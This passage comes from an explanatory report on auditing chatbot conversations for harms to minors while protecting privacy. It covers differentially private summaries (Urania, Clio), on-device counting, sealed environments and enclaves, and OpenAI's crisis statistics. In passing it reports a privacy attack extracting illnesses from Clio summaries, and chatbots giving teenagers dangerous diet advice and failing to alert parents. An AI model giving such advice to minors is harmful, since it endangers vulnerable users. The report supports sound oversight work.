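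Liu and colleagues applied differential privacy to a whole system modeled on Clio. Their program, Urania, picks keywords for each conversation from a fixed list and adds noise to the keyword counts and group sizes. A model then writes each summary from the keywords alone. Compared with a version that had no privacy guarantee, Urania captured 72% of the topics at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Urania protects each conversation separately, so a teenager who uses a chatbot every day gets less protection than one who uses it once.

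The noise does make attacks less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, the illnesses they extracted were correct only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. Urania's output sometimes included an illness that nobody in the group had mentioned. In a safety audit, differential privacy works well for counting common failures but can hide rare ones.

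### Counting without storing the text

A company can also count failures without storing any text, just as it can produce the yearly referral counts that California's SB 243 requires. Its server has to hold a message in memory to answer it, so a classifier could check the exchange then and add one to a counter for "dangerous diet advice, ages 13 to 15" before the server discards the text.

The classifier can also run on the user's phone and send the company only the result. Apple's Communication Safety feature checks images on the phone. If a child receives a nude photo, the phone blurs it and shows a warning, and Apple doesn't see the photo. Messages to a chatbot that runs on a company's servers still have to leave the phone, so this method fully protects privacy only if the chatbot also runs on the phone.

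The phone can even add noise before it reports, so that the company never learns the true answer for any child. At ε = 1, it would report the true answer about 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The company can correct the total for this known error rate, but with 10,000 children the typical error would still be about 96, compared with 1.4 if the company collected true answers and added the noise itself. If 100 of the children had received dangerous advice, the error would be almost as large as the count.

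As with the SB 243 counts, nobody can tell afterwards whether a lower number comes from a safer chatbot or a worse classifier. When the company replaces its classifier, it could run the old and new ones together for a month and test both on simulated conversations, but people would still need to read a small random sample of real chats.

### Sealed computing environments

An auditor may not trust counts that the company designed and calculated itself. The auditor can instead write a program that runs on the raw logs in a sealed computing environment, which releases only approved results. This lets the auditor choose the questions without seeing any chats.

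Medical researchers in England already work this way. On a platform called OpenSAFELY, they write programs using dummy data. The programs then run on patients' records where those records are stored, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2020, researchers used OpenSAFELY to study COVID-19 deaths among 17 million adults.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the closest equivalent for chatbots. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and gave the teams only summaries and counts. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, safety or confidential information, or to correct errors, but the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. None of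 the three studies was about minors.

Anthropic found the program slow and expensive. Mistakes were also hard to catch, because nobody could compare the results with the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on public chats they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude users' chats. Anthropic says staff also reviewed every summary before releasing it, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study.

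The researchers had to trust Anthropic to draw a fair sample and run their questions correctly. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the computer's owner, could reduce this need for trust. It produces a signed record of which program ran, which an auditor could use to confirm that nobody had changed the program.

The record can't prove that the company gave the program all of its logs. An auditor could check by having 50 conversations about crash diets through test accounts and seeing whether the program finds them. Enclaves can also fail, and researchers extracted data from Intel's in 2018. The company also needs to inspect the auditor's program before it runs, since a carelessly written or malicious one could copy a child's words into its results.

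### What companies have published

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for users of all ages:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
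| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of them was 1.2 million people.

The true rate could be quite different, because small errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. Suppose OpenAI's software catches 80% of users who show signs of suicidal intent. If it never flags anyone else, a measured rate of 0.15% means the true rate is about 0.19%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, the true rate is only about 0.06%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms and warns that later figures may not be comparable, but it doesn't give the error rates outsiders would need to correct the estimate.

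OpenAI also estimated that an update reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. This figure depends on what counts as a satisfactory response, and the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate of suicidal conversations for minors. It released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, as outside tests were finding failures in its parental alerts, according to Chakarian (2026: *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The figures that reached the press measured time spent using ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters story.

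OpenAI also cited, as evidence that its break reminders work, that nearly half of the teenagers who saw one stopped within five minutes. But many conversations end within five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to show the reminder to a random half of eligible teenagers and compare how many in each group stopped, which it could do without reading any conversations.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims about safeguards, but not its estimates of how common crises are. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to test how ChatGPT treats teenagers, and found that it refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. According to the institute, OpenAI has also promised new safety evaluations for users under 18, but evaluations measure how the chatbot responds, not how often minors need help.

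Anthropic has released the summaries and counts from its three outside studies, so anyone can reanalyze them. But it warns against using a group's size to estimate how common a harm is. If Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even when nothing went wrong. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% cover several topics, so a homework chat that turned to self-harm could appear only under homework. To measure how often something happens, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

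### When the question is about one child

Suppose a sealed audit finds that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice in 4% of conversations in which 13- to 15-year-olds asked about skipping meals. OpenAI would know how often its safeguard failed and could measure the rate again after fixing it. The mother of the 14-year-old would have reason to worry, but she wouldn't know whether her son had received the advice. An aggregate system leaves out single cases on purpose, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't identify rare patterns such as one example of extreme misuse.

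Harm that develops over months is also hard to see this way. Clio summarizes each conversation separately, so it would have put Adam Raine's early questions about geometry and his later ones about suicide in different groups. To detect the change, software would have to link the conversations to one account.

All these methods, except counts made in memory or on a phone, need the original conversations to exist when the software runs. If a company deletes ordinary chats after 30 days, an auditor has 30 days to ask a question about them. Those counts don't solve this problem, because they include only what somebody had already decided to count. If a parent reported a new kind of harm in June, nobody could go back and count how many other children it had affected in March.
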